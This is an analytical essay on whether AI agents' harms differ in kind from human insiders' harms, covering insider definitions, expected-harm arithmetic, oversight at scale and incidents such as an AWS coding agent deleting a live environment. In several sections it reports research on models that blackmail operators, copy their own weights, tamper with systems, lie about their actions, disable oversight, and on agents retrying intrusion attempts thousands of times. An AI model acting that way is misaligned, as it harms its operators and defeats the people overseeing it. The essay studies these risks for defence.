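# Whether AI agents' speed and scale make their harms different in kind from those of human insiders

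## Insiders, AI agents and four meanings of a difference in kind

Insider risk is the chance that someone with legitimate access to an organisation's data, systems or premises causes harm through that access, on purpose or by mistake. For most of the subject's history, these insiders were people, such as clerks, engineers, contractors and occasionally spies. Organisations now also give access to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to pursue a goal with little or no human approval of each step. An agent may read a company's mail, query its customer database and change its files, and it can do this much faster than an employee and in many copies at once. People disagree about whether the harm an agent can do is a new kind of harm or the old kind from a new source. Some of that disagreement is about words, because "different in kind" can mean at least four things.

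### Who counts as an insider

The usual American wording for insider threats goes back to an executive order of October 2011, which opens the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). The order created the National Insider Threat Task Force, which traces its origin to the WikiLeaks release of thousands of classified documents. The *National Insider Threat Policy* of November 2012 defines an insider as "Any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource", where resources include personnel, facilities, information, equipment, networks and systems. It defines an insider threat as the threat that an insider will use this access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States.

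*Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (National Insider Threat Task Force, 2016) applies the same definition to any organisation, whether or not it holds government secrets. The harms it lists are theft of proprietary information, damage to systems and interruption of normal business. The U.S. Department of Commerce uses almost the same sentence, with "risk" in place of "threat". "Risk" is the better word here because "threat" suggests someone with a motive.

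On this definition, access alone makes someone an insider, so every employee with a login is one, though most never do any harm. Martin, a former head of Britain's protective security agency, and Mercer, an AI researcher, use the word more narrowly. Their paper *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) defines a human insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and adds that the definition still works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". The same change works in the Task Force's definition, which is wider and more useful for a comparison. An insider is then any person or system to which an organisation has given legitimate access, whether or not they do harm.

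The word "unwittingly" covers both careless and manipulated insiders. Unlike a malicious insider, who means to do harm for gain or out of a grievance, a careless insider has no such intent. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), divides carelessness into negligence and accidents. A negligent employee knows the rule and ignores it, for example by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door. An accident is something like mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. A manipulated insider does an outsider's work without knowing it; the National Insider Threat Task Force warns of employees whom adversaries deceive into advancing their objectives. CISA classes clicking on a malicious link as an accident, but manipulation deserves its own category because an outsider intends the harm. *Mission Assurance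 for Senior Leaders*, a job aid from the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), calls the unwitting insider "just as harmful as the malicious one."

Carelessness and manipulation apply fairly easily to agents, since AI models make mistakes and outsiders can steer them. Malice is harder to apply, because it depends on intent. Martin and Mercer suggest that a language model's "intent" might lie in its design or its instructions, or might emerge from neither. The comparison with human insiders does not require settling that question. An unsanctioned action is an act by an agent outside what its operator authorised, and an investigator can establish one by comparing the agent's log with its instructions, without knowing what happens inside the model.

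A disclosure of protected information to someone not entitled to it is called a leak if it is deliberate and a spill if it is accidental, but official definitions vary. *Unauthorized Disclosure of Classified Information for DoD and Industry*, a training guide for cleared staff from the Center for Development of Security Excellence, defines a leak as a deliberate disclosure to the media and a spill as a disclosure across computer systems, accidental or intentional. DISA treats spillage as one kind of leak. Comparing incident counts from different agencies therefore requires checking which definitions each agency uses.

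### How an agent comes to hold an insider's position

An employee gets access through hiring, a badge and a login, while an agent gets it through credentials, permissions and tools. Credentials are an account and a key that other systems accept. The agent inherits its permissions from the person or department running it. Tools are software functions that let a model send a message, run a query or edit a file. In May 2026 CISA (2026) and partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance on adopting AI agents. TechInformed, reporting on the guidance, describes language models that work with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows, and adds that some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task.

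Suppose a sales manager switches on an agent to handle her correspondence. She connects her mailbox, calendar and the company's shared drive, and the agent works under her account, so it can open whatever she can. Six years ago she sat on a pay committee. Nobody removed her access to the committee's folder, and she has forgotten about it. The agent's search tool goes through the folder on the first afternoon, along with everything else. The following week a client writes to ask for "the latest figures", and the agent attaches a salary spreadsheet.

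That is an unintentional spill. The manager could have made the same mistake on any day in those six years, but she had no reason to open the folder. Her reach (everything her permissions let her read, change or delete) was always far larger than what she used. Security staff call the slow build-up of old permissions privilege creep. Martin and Mercer expect it to happen with agents too, partly because an AI system might persuade a manager that it cannot do its job without more access. They also expect AI insiders to have access to more information than people on average, because organisations deploy these systems to process large volumes of it.

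The position is no longer unusual. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, has reached over 1.3 million users, and that agents personnel build on it may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The user count doesn't distinguish people who run agents from those who only ask a chatbot questions.

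### The arithmetic of expected harm

Martin and Mercer define a security risk as the amount of harm that is likely to arise if no one takes further action. That is one quantity with several things folded into it, and it helps to unfold them:

expected harm = exposure × probability of a harmful act per action × harm per act

Exposure is the number of actions that could go wrong. In an invented example, a clerk sends 50 messages a day for 250 working days, or 12,500 a year. One message in 10,000 leaks something confidential to the wrong person, and each leak costs the firm $1,000. An agent sends a hundred times as many messages, but each is a tenth as likely to cause a leak.

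| | Messages a year | Chance of a spill per message | Cost per spill | Spills a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 12,500 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | 1.25 | $1,250 |
| Agent | 1,250,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 | 12.5 | $12,500 |

At this firm, people are more error-prone than agents, yet the agent will do more damage this year than the clerk. Both are true because the first is about probability per action and the second is about total harm. The agent does the work of a hundred clerks, whose 125 spills would cost the firm $125,000, so per message the agent is ten times safer. Which comparison matters depends on whether the firm would have sent 1.25 million messages without it. I suspect that in most offices the volume grows because the agent is there, in which case the agent does add to the firm's exposure.

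Speed and scale can affect any of the three factors. They increase exposure, since faster work and more copies both mean more actions. The probability per action can rise because steps come too quickly for a person to read and approve each one, so a mistake that a colleague would have caught goes through. It can also fall because, as Martin and Mercer note, AI systems do not act on grievances against their manager.

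Many harmful acts continue until someone stops them, and the harm per act is then roughly the rate of loss multiplied by the time to containment. That time runs from the first harmful act until the actor is stopped, including the time it takes anyone to notice. A person who copies 10 customer records a minute for an hour takes 600. Software that copies 1,000 a minute takes 60,000 in the same hour, unless its account can open only 5,000, in which case it has them all after five minutes. In that case the software is a hundred times faster but does about eight times the harm. Reach limits how much harm speed can add, and much of the argument about access depends on how tightly organisations actually restrict reach.

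The formula gives the average harm, which doesn't show how likely a very large loss is. If a firm runs 100 agents, each with a 1% chance this year of an error that costs $10,000, the expected harm is $10,000. If the errors are independent, the firm has about a 63% chance of at least one and practically no chance of all 100. If the agents are copies of one model and the same flaw makes them all fail together, the firm has a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. This is called correlated failure, in which many actors make the same mistake for the same reason. The expected harm is still $10,000, but a firm that could absorb several small losses might not survive the large one.

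### Four tests

A claim that agents' harms differ in kind from those of human insiders could be an answer to any of these questions:

1. Can agents cause a type of harm that no human insider could?
2. Is the harm larger by orders of magnitude?
3. Do safeguards that work on people fail on agents?
4. Does responsibility for the harm fall differently?

The first test is hard to pass because human insiders already cause so many types of harm. Martin and Mercer list fraud, blackmail, theft, sabotage, violence, leaking, terrorism and espionage, and hold that AI insiders could in principle do or facilitate any of them. To pass, an agent would have to cause a type of harm that is not on the list. One candidate is a model copying its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of the organisation that runs it. Human employees cannot copy themselves, but an engineer could steal the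 same file, and Pistillo and colleagues place self-copying under existing headings such as unauthorised disclosure and theft. Whether it counts as a new type of harm depends on how narrowly the types are defined.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the second test requires at least a hundredfold difference. The test is meaningful only if the agent and the person have the same access. Otherwise the difference in harm could come from one account being more powerful than the other, since a powerful account is dangerous whoever uses it.

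The third test concerns what an organisation can do about the harm. Under the *National Insider Threat Policy* and its minimum standards, cleared employees must sign an agreement acknowledging that evidence from network monitoring could count against them in criminal proceedings. The monitoring might work well on an agent, but the signed agreement is meant to influence someone who wants to avoid prosecution. An agent could therefore pass this test on some safeguards and fail it on others, even where the harm is familiar.

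Courts can hold people responsible by punishing them, at least in theory. Martin and Mercer find it unclear whether an AI system could be meaningfully accountable, and find no agreement on who should be held accountable instead. CISA lists accountability gaps among the new risks that come with agents' autonomy and interconnectedness.

The sales manager's agent shows that the tests can give different results for the same harm. Its spill fails the first test because CISA gives sending a business document to the wrong company as an example of human accident. It fails the second because only one file went to one client. But there is a good case that it passes the fourth, because it is harder to say whose mistake it was than if the manager had attached the file herself. The manager did not choose the attachment, the IT department that approved the agent never saw the message, and the vendor did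 not know that the firm kept a pay committee's folder on a shared drive.

### The human comparators and the three views

All four tests also compare the agent with a human, and the choice of human can decide the answer. The natural choice is a single employee, who can do a great deal of harm. The National Insider Threat Task Force describes the case of American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company whose software controlled wind turbines. An employee in Austria with access to the right server stole the source code for the company's largest customer, the Chinese firm Sinovel, in return for $20,000. American Superconductor was worth over $1 billion at the start of 2011 and about $87 million in late 2015. The theft alone does not explain the whole decline, since Sinovel had supplied over 70% of the company's revenue and stopped taking its shipments. But the theft involved only one person and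 one program, and it did not require unusual speed.

A small organised group of insiders is a fairer comparison for a fleet of agents than a lone employee is. The members pool their access, and each can open something that the others cannot. The same guide mentions a real case in which a retired research scientist recruited former colleagues, still in their jobs, to steal trade secrets for sale overseas. CISA has a category for collusive threats, though it reserves the term for insiders who work with an outside party. Human groups have limits, including the need to recruit people who will keep quiet, but if five colleagues could do a harm together, that harm is not unique to agents.

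There are three competing views on these questions. One is that agents' speed, number and ability to combine data make a leak or misuse by them a different kind of harm. The opposing view is that the harms are the same, that access determines their size, and that ordinary human error is just as likely. Pistillo and colleagues support the claim that the harms are the same, calling the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. A third, intermediate view is that agents differ from people only in degree, but that a large enough difference in degree becomes a difference in kind.

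## The case that AI agents' harms are different in kind

The view that agents' harms differ in kind rests on several claims that its holders mostly make separately. In its strongest form, it joins them into one argument:

1. Agents act faster than people can respond.
2. An agent can combine everything it can read.
3. One model can run as many copies, all with the same weights.
4. These advantages multiply one another.
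5. Safeguards against insiders assume a small number of people working at a human pace.
6. Therefore, an organisation that gives agents an employee's access faces harm of a different kind from anything an employee could do.

This argument does not require the agent to be malicious or careless. An agent that errs as rarely as a good clerk still works faster than the clerk and can run as many copies at once.

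### What each premise would establish

In the earlier example of copied customer records, the software takes in 36 seconds what a person takes in an hour. To limit the loss to that amount, a security team would have to notice and stop the software within those 36 seconds. If agents are this much faster than the people responding to them, their harm passes the test of size, provided the agent's account can open enough records. It also passes the test of safeguards where the safeguard is a person stepping in. It does not pass the test of a new type, because the same records are taken either way.

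The premise about combining data describes what security staff call aggregation, in which individually harmless items together reveal something sensitive. For example, someone might infer a planned merger from two directors' travel bookings and a law firm's invoice, none of them secret. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of documents, so 40 documents make 780 pairs and 40,000 make about 800 million. Nearly all of those pairs are worthless, and a model that has read two documents will not necessarily connect them. But if agents do combine whatever they can read, the premise supports the claim that their harms pass the test of size. It might even support the claim that they pass the test of a new type, but only if an agent reached a conclusion that no group of human analysts could have reached from the same documents. The merger example doesn't meet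 that condition, because a patient clerk could infer the merger from the same three papers.

Copying also matters because agents that run on the same model can fail in the same way. If one developer in a team of 100 keeps making dangerous mistakes, the manager can dismiss that developer and lose 1% of the team. If the 100 are copies of one model, whatever led one of them into the mistake is probably present in the other 99. Copies are also less useful for checking each other's work. Suppose that two reviewers each miss one dangerous change in 100. If their misses are independent, only one in 10,000 gets past both, but if they are copies with exactly the same blind spots, it is still one in 100. Real copies will fall somewhere in between, because they get different instructions and see different files. The premise that agents are copies therefore supports a difference in kind under the test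 of safeguards. It also does so under the test of size, because correlated failures make the worst loss larger even if the average loss doesn't grow. It could also bear on responsibility, because when the same mistake turns up at a thousand firms, the company that made the model seems more to blame than any one manager.

The claim that these advantages multiply matters mostly for the size of the harm. The test requires a hundredfold difference. One agent working ten times as fast as an employee falls short of that, as do ten copies working at an employee's pace, but ten copies each working ten times as fast just reach it. However, ten copies sharing one account still cannot take more than that account can access. And if each copy reads a tenth of an archive and they never share what they find, together they can make only about a tenth of the connections that one reader of the whole archive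 could.

The premise about safeguards is nearly the test of safeguards restated, so it needs an argument of its own.

### The access of insiders and the numbers of outsiders

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, made such an argument in June 2025. He starts from the two problems of protecting a company like Facebook from its users and protecting it from its own engineers.

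Users of a social media company need to do only a few things, such as writing posts, so the company can build software that keeps other people's private messages out of reach whatever a user types. The software has to work automatically because there are far too many users for staff to watch. Engineers need much wider access, including to machines that hold user data, and fixed rules cannot cover everything they might do with it, so the company relies on colleagues to check them. A colleague reads new code before it runs near sensitive data, and several engineers have to approve a sensitive command. The company can manage this because it has far fewer engineers than users. Engineers also get few chances to test the defences, since anyone caught trying may lose their job or face arrest.

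Shlegeris thinks AI systems working inside AI companies will combine the hard parts of overseeing engineers and overseeing users. They will need something like an engineer's access to do an engineer's work, and fixed rules cannot contain that access. They will also outnumber the people checking them, as users do.

A hypothetical example shows why that second part matters. Suppose 100 engineers each write four changes a day, and a colleague needs half an hour to read each one. Reading takes each engineer two hours a day, which is tiresome but possible. If agents then add 4,000 changes a day, reading those would take each engineer another 20 hours a day, so either most of the changes go unread or something other than a person reads them.

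Shlegeris's argument is about safeguards and does not depend on a new type of harm, since an AI system that abused an engineer's access would be doing what a bad engineer could do. The most doubtful step in the argument is its claim about access, which Shlegeris himself presents as a guess that may be wrong. If a company can split an engineer's job into narrow tasks and give each agent only the access its task needs, the agents will be as numerous as users but also nearly as restricted, and most of the special difficulty will disappear. The argument also concerns companies that want AI to carry out research and engineering from start to finish, so it applies less well to an agent that only answers customers' mail.

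### Anthropic's comparison with an employee

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, also compares Claude with a human employee. In its example, Claude discovers during a task that the business using it is running a massive fraud. A human employee with the same evidence might go to the authorities, but Anthropic wants Claude to be much more reluctant to act alone. This is partly because Claude "operates at scale" and its errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations" in ways that may have larger consequences or be harder to correct. Anthropic adds that an AI system's actions carry different institutional and legal weight from an individual's.

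Scale alone doesn't show that copies of an agent choose alike because they share weights. Anthropic comes close to making that further claim when it asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, and to think of its answer as more like a policy than an individual choice. A clerk who misjudges a request makes one mistake, but a flawed policy may repeat it every time the request comes in. This supports the premise that copies choose alike, but Anthropic presents it as reasoning about how Claude should behave and doesn't measure how often copies fail together.

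Some of Anthropic's other reasons for caution support the case for a difference in kind less clearly. Anthropic writes that Claude often has limited context and may not know of a legitimate explanation for something that looks suspicious. Claude also cannot always check a claim, take time to reflect or consult a trusted colleague. These limits are reasons to expect more mistakes per action, which would increase the expected harm. But they also qualify the premise about combining data, because an agent could read a firm's entire archive and still not know that the auditors arrived last week.

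Anthropic notes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that enough refusals could stop them. It worries that AI could remove this check by doing the work instead. The same reasoning applies to theft inside a company, although Anthropic does not apply it there. Five employees who plan a theft have to recruit one another, and any of them might refuse or report the rest, whereas someone who directs five copies of a model does not have to recruit anyone. However, copies of a model tend to behave alike, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to take part in such schemes. If one copy reliably refuses, the others probably will too, so a thief who can corrupt one employee in five might get no help from the copies.

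The remark about legal weight belongs to the test of responsibility. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* makes the same point more forcefully. It objects to comparing Claude with a human professional because a professional earns trust by being accountable, while Claude has no licence to revoke and no liability of its own. This is right about the model but goes too far if it means that nobody bears the consequences of a bad decision. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh legal and financial harms to Anthropic that arise because Claude was the one that acted, and businesses that build on Claude accept responsibility for its appropriate use on their platforms. Responsibility moves from the one who acted to the companies behind it. That would be enough to pass the test, but it is a smaller change than having no one to hold responsible.

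### The cheapness of failure

Speed and the ability to run many copies also let an agent fail more often and still continue an attack. David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, makes this argument in an SC Media column written after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A human attacker has to decide how long a target is worth pursuing, because exploration and failed attempts take time. An agent can spend thousands of actions ruling out paths that don't work and keep trying the others. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, describes this as a change in the economics of an attack, because an agent can try several approaches at once and abandon those that fail with little loss.

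Suppose a file is worth $20,000 to a thief and each attempt to reach it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. An attempt is then worth $20 on average, so it is not worth making for a person who spends an hour on it and values that hour at $50. If an agent's attempt costs ten cents, it is worth making, and so is the next one. A person who tries anyway and gives up after 20 attempts has about a 2% chance of getting the file, while an agent that makes 5,000 attempts has a chance of more than 99%.

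That figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that some path to the file exists. If no path exists, all 5,000 attempts fail. The ability to retry with little effort therefore matters most where the defences have a gap that is hard to find, which is why Lorica would re-examine any protection that depends on obscurity or on attackers losing patience.

Both writers focus mainly on attackers from outside the organisation. The argument also applies to an agent with legitimate access, and it may be stronger there, because an insider begins with more paths to try. It also undermines one of the advantages in Shlegeris's comparison, since a company can tolerate its engineers' wide access partly because they cannot keep testing its defences. An employee who tried 5,000 locked folders would be asked to explain why. The log would also record the agent's failed attempts, so this argument depends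 on the premise about speed as well, because the agent has to finish its attempts before anyone reads the log.

### The strong claim and the weaker one

The strong claim is that AI agents can cause a type of harm that no human insider could. The weaker claim is that they cause familiar harm in amounts, or at a pace, that existing defences cannot handle. Evidence for one claim is easy to mistake for evidence for the other.

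Mytton, Lorica and Shlegeris all make the weaker claim. Mytton accepts that a capable person could have found the same flaws, and thinks the difference lies in how long an agent can keep going. Lorica regards most of the weaknesses that agents have exploited as ordinary ones, such as accounts with too much access. Shlegeris's argument is about whether defences work. Anthropic's point about duplicated errors concerns their size and how hard they are to correct. Anthropic does call Claude a "genuinely novel kind of entity", but such an entity can still cause familiar kinds of harm.

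None of them clearly defends the strong claim. The best case for it is probably a single mistake that happens at thousands of organisations on the same day because they all use the same model. No employee works for thousands of organisations, and thousands of employees would be unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day by accident. But each organisation would suffer an ordinary data leak or deletion of files. The event as a whole is a new type of harm only if happening everywhere at once counts as a difference in type rather than size. Calling it a difference in size seems more natural, in which case even this example supports only the weaker claim.

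### What the view must prove

To establish the weaker claim, its proponents have to compare a fleet of agents with a small group of insiders who have the same combined access. If the claim is about size, the fleet has to do at least a hundred times as much harm as the group. If it is about safeguards, a safeguard that works on the group has to fail on the agents because of their speed or number. A firm that never removes old permissions has not shown that access limits fail on agents, because it has not tried them.

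The strong claim would need only one example, but it would have to be a harm that no group of people could do with the same access, however long they took. Allowing unlimited time may seem unfair because some secrets expire, but a group might still uncover them in time. An agent might piece together a merger in an afternoon, while a clerk who needs three weeks may finish after the company has announced it. Fifteen clerks who shared their notes could perhaps do it in a day, so beating one clerk does not show that the agent did something people could not.

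## The case that the harms are the same and human error is as likely

People who think agents and employees cause the same harms rely on three arguments, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the others. The equivalence argument is about what the harms are, the inheritance argument is about what determines their size, and the probability argument is about how often they happen.

### The equivalence argument

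Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, reduce insider risk to two elements: authorised access to an organisation's resources, and actions that can do damage. Their memo is about US national security, but the elements fit any organisation, and neither requires the insider to be human. A model on a classified network has authorised access, and researchers have seen models act against their operators' wishes, so Pistillo and colleagues conclude that AI models pose the same insider risks as staff.

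The memo supports the claim that the harms are the same by matching each harmful behaviour it takes from AI research to a heading in existing US guidance. The table pairs these headings with human acts. Two of the human examples are the cases of Chelsea Manning and Terry Childs, and the other three are generic.

| What the model does | Existing heading | A human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Covertly reports information to outsiders | Leak | Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, sent classified reports to online news outlets |
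| Blackmails its developer or operator | Leak | An employee threatens to publish a manager's secret |
| Discloses information by mistake | Spill | An employee mistypes an email address |
| Tampers with a task or system | Sabotage, or a cyber threat | Terry Childs, a network engineer, denied San Francisco control over parts of its own network |
| Copies its own weights elsewhere | Unauthorised disclosure, cyber threat or theft | An engineer steals the same file |

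The mapping works well for spills and sabotage, because the guidance defines them largely by their effect on the organisation. Deleting code stops a service whether a person or an AI agent does it. Blackmail fits less well under leaks, since a blackmailer may never disclose anything if the victim gives in. But human insiders have long committed blackmail, so the poor fit doesn't make it a new type of harm.

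In experiments, models have covertly sought access to restricted tools, lied about what they did and tried to disable oversight. Pistillo and colleagues treat these behaviours as things that could make an insider's harm worse, rather than as a separate category, and point out that some human insiders hid their actions for decades. They also warn that behaviour in controlled adversarial tests may not carry over to ordinary use, so the experiments show that models can do these things but not how often they would.

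Some security staff already treat AI agents like human insiders. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ recommends checking agents for "all of the usual insider things", such as opening unusual resources or attempting operations that don't fit their role. His colleague Paul Reid adds that agents work with more speed and force than people did. Both can be right, since agents could show the same warning signs as human insiders but leave much less time to act on them.

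*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) is more cautious, calling a scheming AI (one that secretly pursues its own aims) only "somewhat analogous" to a human insider. It compares a safety argument for a company it calls RobotCorp with British guidance on human insiders. The argument had left out the possibilities that an AI might influence employees for the worse or help another malicious actor get into the company's systems. People have always been able to manipulate colleagues and help outsiders get in, so both fit existing categories of insider harm. But an investigator who asks only whether a person or an AI caused the harm could miss cases where they caused it together.

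If the mapping is right, the agent behaviours researchers have seen so far don't meet the test for a new type of harm. The harms could still differ in size, because both elements of the definition are yes-or-no conditions. An intern who can delete one folder meets them as fully as an administrator who can delete the whole archive. The mapping is therefore consistent with Shlegeris's point, repeated in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), that agents have an insider's broad access and could act at an outsider's scale.

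Pistillo and colleagues allow that the national security risk from AI models may be higher than from people, because existing insider programmes do not yet cover the models. This is consistent with calling the two risks indistinguishable, since the extra risk would come from missing safeguards rather than from a difference between models and people. They want government agencies to test models adversarially for each use, monitor them continuously, and add controls that still prevent harm if a model gets past both. Their paper therefore does not support the argument that agents need no special attention because the harms are the same.

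### The inheritance argument

In *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) argues that agents amplify risks an organisation already has, through the access it gives them. Cosgrove is chief marketing officer at Mimecast, which sells email security, so she has a commercial interest in how firms understand the problem, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The sales manager's forgotten permission was a risk for six years before her agent opened the folder, and removing it would have prevented the agent from sending the spreadsheet.

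*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and other national cyber agencies, takes a similar position on access. It says that "Privileges assigned to agents directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". It treats AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and recommends that organisations manage them within existing security frameworks. But it also predicts that agents' autonomy will amplify conventional risks, and warns that governance designed for people does not always work on agents.

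An outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 shows how much a failure can depend on access. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times's account, which is based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let an AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and it chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one region. The company blamed a misconfigured access role and said the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action.

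The two accounts differ on blame, but access matters in both. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the newspaper reported that the engineers did not need the second person's approval normally required for such changes. Tighter permissions or a second reviewer might well have prevented the outage. However, Amazon's comparison with manual action shows only that an engineer with those permissions could also have deleted the environment. An engineer might instead have found a less drastic way to make the change, and the permissions do not explain why the agent chose deletion.

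The claim that access sets the size of a harm has a similar gap, because access sets only the maximum. Suppose the sales manager's account can open 50,000 files. She opens 500 of them in a year, and her agent searches them all in an afternoon. Both have the same access, but the agent has read a hundred times as many files. Most of those files are harmless, so the harm need not be a hundred times larger. Even so, permissions that did little damage for years when a person used them can do more when an agent does. "Amplify" is a fair word for that, and anyone who uses it concedes that the amount of harm can change when the access does not.

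People can also use an agent's inherited access to do things they aren't authorised to do themselves. The agencies imagine an organisation that lets an update agent change files on all its devices. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clear some security logs, and it does both. The employee could not have deleted the logs directly. A human administrator might have done the same, but would have had a chance to ask why someone outside IT wanted the logs deleted.

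An incident at Meta is harder to fit into the argument, because the agent's own access did not matter. Kairinos, in *AI agents create new risks requiring continuous monitoring and oversight*, describes how an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, an agent answered, and an employee followed its flawed advice. Unauthorised engineers could then see sensitive user data for over two hours. Kairinos, whose company RAIDS AI monitors AI systems, considers this a fundamentally different threat from the one most organisations plan for. That seems too strong, since a confident colleague could have posted the same bad answer. But limiting an agent's permissions is still not enough to limit the harm, because the agent can also do damage through the permissions of anyone who follows its advice.

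### Agents as automation

Some IT practitioners reject the comparison with employees altogether. They see an agent as automation, like a script or macro, which a human administrator controls and remains responsible for. People have long used scripts to do harm at machine speed. For example, an administrator who expects to lose his job could write a ten-line script that deletes 20,000 accounts in two minutes.

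This reply seriously weakens the argument from speed. In the earlier example, a person copied 10 customer records a minute while software copied 1,000, but the person was working by hand. An employee who can write a script can also copy 1,000 a minute, so the fair comparison for bulk copying and deletion is between an agent and an employee with a script.

The comparison works less well when the task requires judgement. A simple script can copy 20,000 emails, but it cannot read them and work out which three reveal a merger. Writing a script also takes some skill, whereas almost anyone can instruct an agent in plain English. An agent also chooses many of its own steps instead of following ones written in advance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in interim advice that agents can pursue goals in unintended ways if their operators do not define those goals clearly. Professional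 Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* covers the advice and quotes Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a software security company, who rejects the word "tool" and compares deploying an agent to taking on "a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission."

Treating agents as automation also affects who is responsible. In IT Brew's *How IT pros should think of AI security risk*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objects to calling a model "rogue" merely because nobody could predict how it would carry out a badly worded task, or because someone deployed it without proper safeguards. In TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable calls the label "a dangerous way of deflecting blame." If they are right, people remain responsible, as they do when a script goes wrong, but it still has to be settled which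 people, as with the salary spreadsheet.

### Three meanings of "as likely"

The argument that human error is as likely starts from how common ordinary mistakes are. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by the security company Trellix in which careless people account for the largest share of insider incidents. A clerk who attaches the wrong file will rarely make the news, while an agent that deletes a live system may. On this view, people who worry about agents remember a few striking failures but have stopped noticing the steady flow of human ones.

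That is a reasonable warning, but "as likely" needs a denominator. It could mean any of the following:

- Per action: an agent and a person are equally likely to cause harm each time they do something.
- Per worker: one agent and one employee are equally likely to cause harm in a year.
- Per organisation and year: all of a firm's agents together cause harm as often as all its employees together.

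Counting harmful mistakes per action and per worker can give opposite answers about whether humans or agents err more, even at the same firm. Suppose a firm has 500 employees, who each take 10,000 actions a year and make a harmful mistake in one of every 100,000. It also runs 20 agents, which each take a million actions a year and make a harmful mistake in one of every million. The employees err ten times as often per action and make 50 harmful mistakes a year to the agents' 20, but the average agent makes one a year and the average employee makes one every ten years.

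| | Mistakes per million actions | Mistakes per worker a year | Mistakes per organisation a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Agents | 1 | 1 | 20 |

An agent is a tenth as likely as an employee to make a mistake on any given action, but each agent makes ten times as many mistakes overall. Across the whole firm, the agents make fewer than half as many mistakes as the employees. Both groups will almost certainly make at least one mistake this year, so they are "equally likely" to err only in a sense that is of no use to the firm.

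The first two readings also depend on what the firm counts as an action or a worker. If an agent's log records ten steps for what an employee would call one action, the agents' mistakes per comparable action rise to the employees' rate. If each agent hands its work to ten sub-agents and the firm counts those as the workers, it has 200 sub-agents averaging 0.1 mistakes each, the same as an employee. Neither change affects what the agents did. The figure per organisation avoids both problems, but it depends heavily on how many agents the firm runs. A firm with one agent will probably find that people cause nearly all its incidents, but that is little help in deciding whether to run a thousand.

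Amazon said it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, The Decoder reports. Even if that is true per action, an AI agent could still make more mistakes than a human worker by taking more actions. Amazon's statement also covers only what the company had seen, and outsiders can't check it without knowing how many actions were taken with and without AI tools.

Even a well-defined claim that humans and agents are equally likely to make mistakes would not show that their mistakes are equally severe. Suppose each of the employees' 50 mistakes costs $1,000, for a total of $50,000. If 19 of the agents' 20 mistakes also cost $1,000 each but one costs $500,000, the agents cost the firm $519,000, about ten times as much, despite making fewer mistakes.

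Amazon's later outages show how hard it can be to tell whether agents' mistakes include such damaging exceptions. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) covers an internal briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected a great deal. The note listed AI-assisted changes among the incidents' characteristics. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. If so, the note is weak evidence that AI makes failures larger. But showing that AI does not make them larger would require comparing how much damage people's and agents' failures do, not just how often each makes mistakes.

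## The view that a large enough difference in degree becomes one of kind

Only a lack of interest kept the sales manager out of the pay committee's folder for six years. On the middle view, AI agents matter mainly because they remove this kind of protection. The harm is familiar, but it used to be rare because causing it took effort, and nobody had written a rule against something hardly anyone would bother to do.

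American lawyers have argued about this idea for decades, mostly in disputes over records and police surveillance.

### Scattered records and long-term tracking

In *US Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a man's rap sheet from journalists who had requested it, on the grounds that releasing it would invade his privacy. A rap sheet is a compiled list of a person's arrests, charges and convictions, and much of that information is already public somewhere. But the justices saw a vast difference between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary held in one place. The work of searching had protected the man's privacy, and releasing the summary would have removed that protection.

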